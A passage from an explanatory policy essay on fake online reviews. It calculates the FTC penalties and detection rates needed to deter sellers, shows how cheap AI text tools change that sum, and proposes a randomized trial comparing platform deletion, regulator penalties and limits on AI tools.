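| What the company would actually pay | Chance needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| $26,544,000, the ceiling for 500 reviews | 0.75% |
| $1,000,000 | 20% |
| $750,000, as in the TruHeight settlement | 27% |
| $250,000, as in the Devumi settlement | 80% |
| Less than $200,000 | Even certainty is not enough |

With the maximum penalty, the FTC would need to catch fewer than one cheating seller in a hundred to deter cheating. With a $1 million penalty, it would need to catch one in five. Even if only 1,500 sellers were cheating, that would require 300 successful cases a year, and the FTC has brought a handful since its review rule took effect. The last row of the table applies to many small sellers, such as a company with $150,000 in the bank.

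The calculation leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the fear of being sued personally, which all make cheating less attractive. It also assumes that sellers know the odds, and many probably don't know what the penalty is.

### How cheap text changes the sum

AI hardly changes how likely a penalty must be to deter a seller that expects to gain $200,000 from fake reviews. Buying 500 reviews of a $25 product that costs $15 to make would cost about $9,700 under the formula used by He and colleagues, while the AI writing tool Rytr charged $29 a month for unlimited text. After deducting these costs from the gain, the seller would be deterred by a 19 per cent chance of a $1 million penalty if it bought the reviews, and by a 20 per cent chance if it used AI.

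The change is much greater for a business that would gain only $5,000 from fake reviews. It would have lost money by paying $9,700 for them, so it had no financial reason to buy them even without enforcement. With a $29 subscription, it makes a profit of nearly $5,000. Far more businesses could gain $5,000 from fake reviews than could gain $200,000. If ten times as many businesses cheat and the FTC brings the same number of cases, each one's chance of being caught falls by nine-tenths, for example from 20 per cent to 2 per cent.

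This applies mainly to sites that accept reviews without proof of purchase. Where a platform requires a purchase, a seller that wants 500 fake reviews still has to buy its own product 500 times, so having AI write them for free saves it very little. Requiring proof of purchase may therefore do more than a higher maximum fine to offset the low cost of AI-written reviews.

Fast deletion also makes fines more effective. If a marketplace removed most of the fakes within a day and cut the supplement company's gain from $200,000 to $20,000, a 2 per cent chance of a $1 million penalty would deter the company.

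### A trial to find out who can best prevent the harm

The evidence favours acting through platforms, but partly because platforms have the data and researchers have studied them most. Nobody has compared platform action with penalties for sellers or limits on AI tools in the same market at the same time.

A large marketplace, a regulator and several AI companies could do so by dividing product categories at random into four groups:

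- In the first, nothing would change.
- In the second, the marketplace would pass evidence about cheats to the regulator, which would tell sellers in advance and then seek penalties.
- In the third, the marketplace would delete suspected fakes within a day and put warnings on the products' pages.
- In the fourth, the AI companies would limit how many reviews one account could generate for products in those categories.

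*Consequences of Rating Inflation* provides a precedent for an experiment on this scale. Researchers persuaded a food delivery platform to inflate restaurant ratings in one area and leave them unchanged elsewhere. They chose an area fairly isolated from the rest of the city so that customers would not see both kinds of rating. The review trial would need similar care, because a seller blocked in one category might move its fake reviews to another. It would also have to run for at least two years, because penalties take so long to arrive.

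The researchers should measure harm to shoppers, for example by having a laboratory test a sample of the products and counting how many people bought the bad ones. They would also need to count honest reviews removed by mistake and record what each method cost. The limits on AI tools would be the most informative part, because sellers might switch to another tool or an open-weight model. Purchases of bad products would then stay the same, and holding tool providers liable for fake reviews would have little practical benefit. If purchases fell, the case for pursuing companies like Rytr would be much stronger than it is now.

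The main obstacle to measuring the effect of enforcement is access to data. *Competition Bureau loses bid for Amazon data in fake reviews case* (Canadian Grocer, March 2026) reported that an appeal court had refused to order Amazon to hand over data that Canada's competition authority wanted for its investigation into reviews. A regulator negotiating undertakings has more leverage, and could ask the platform to introduce its new measures in some categories before others, in random order.
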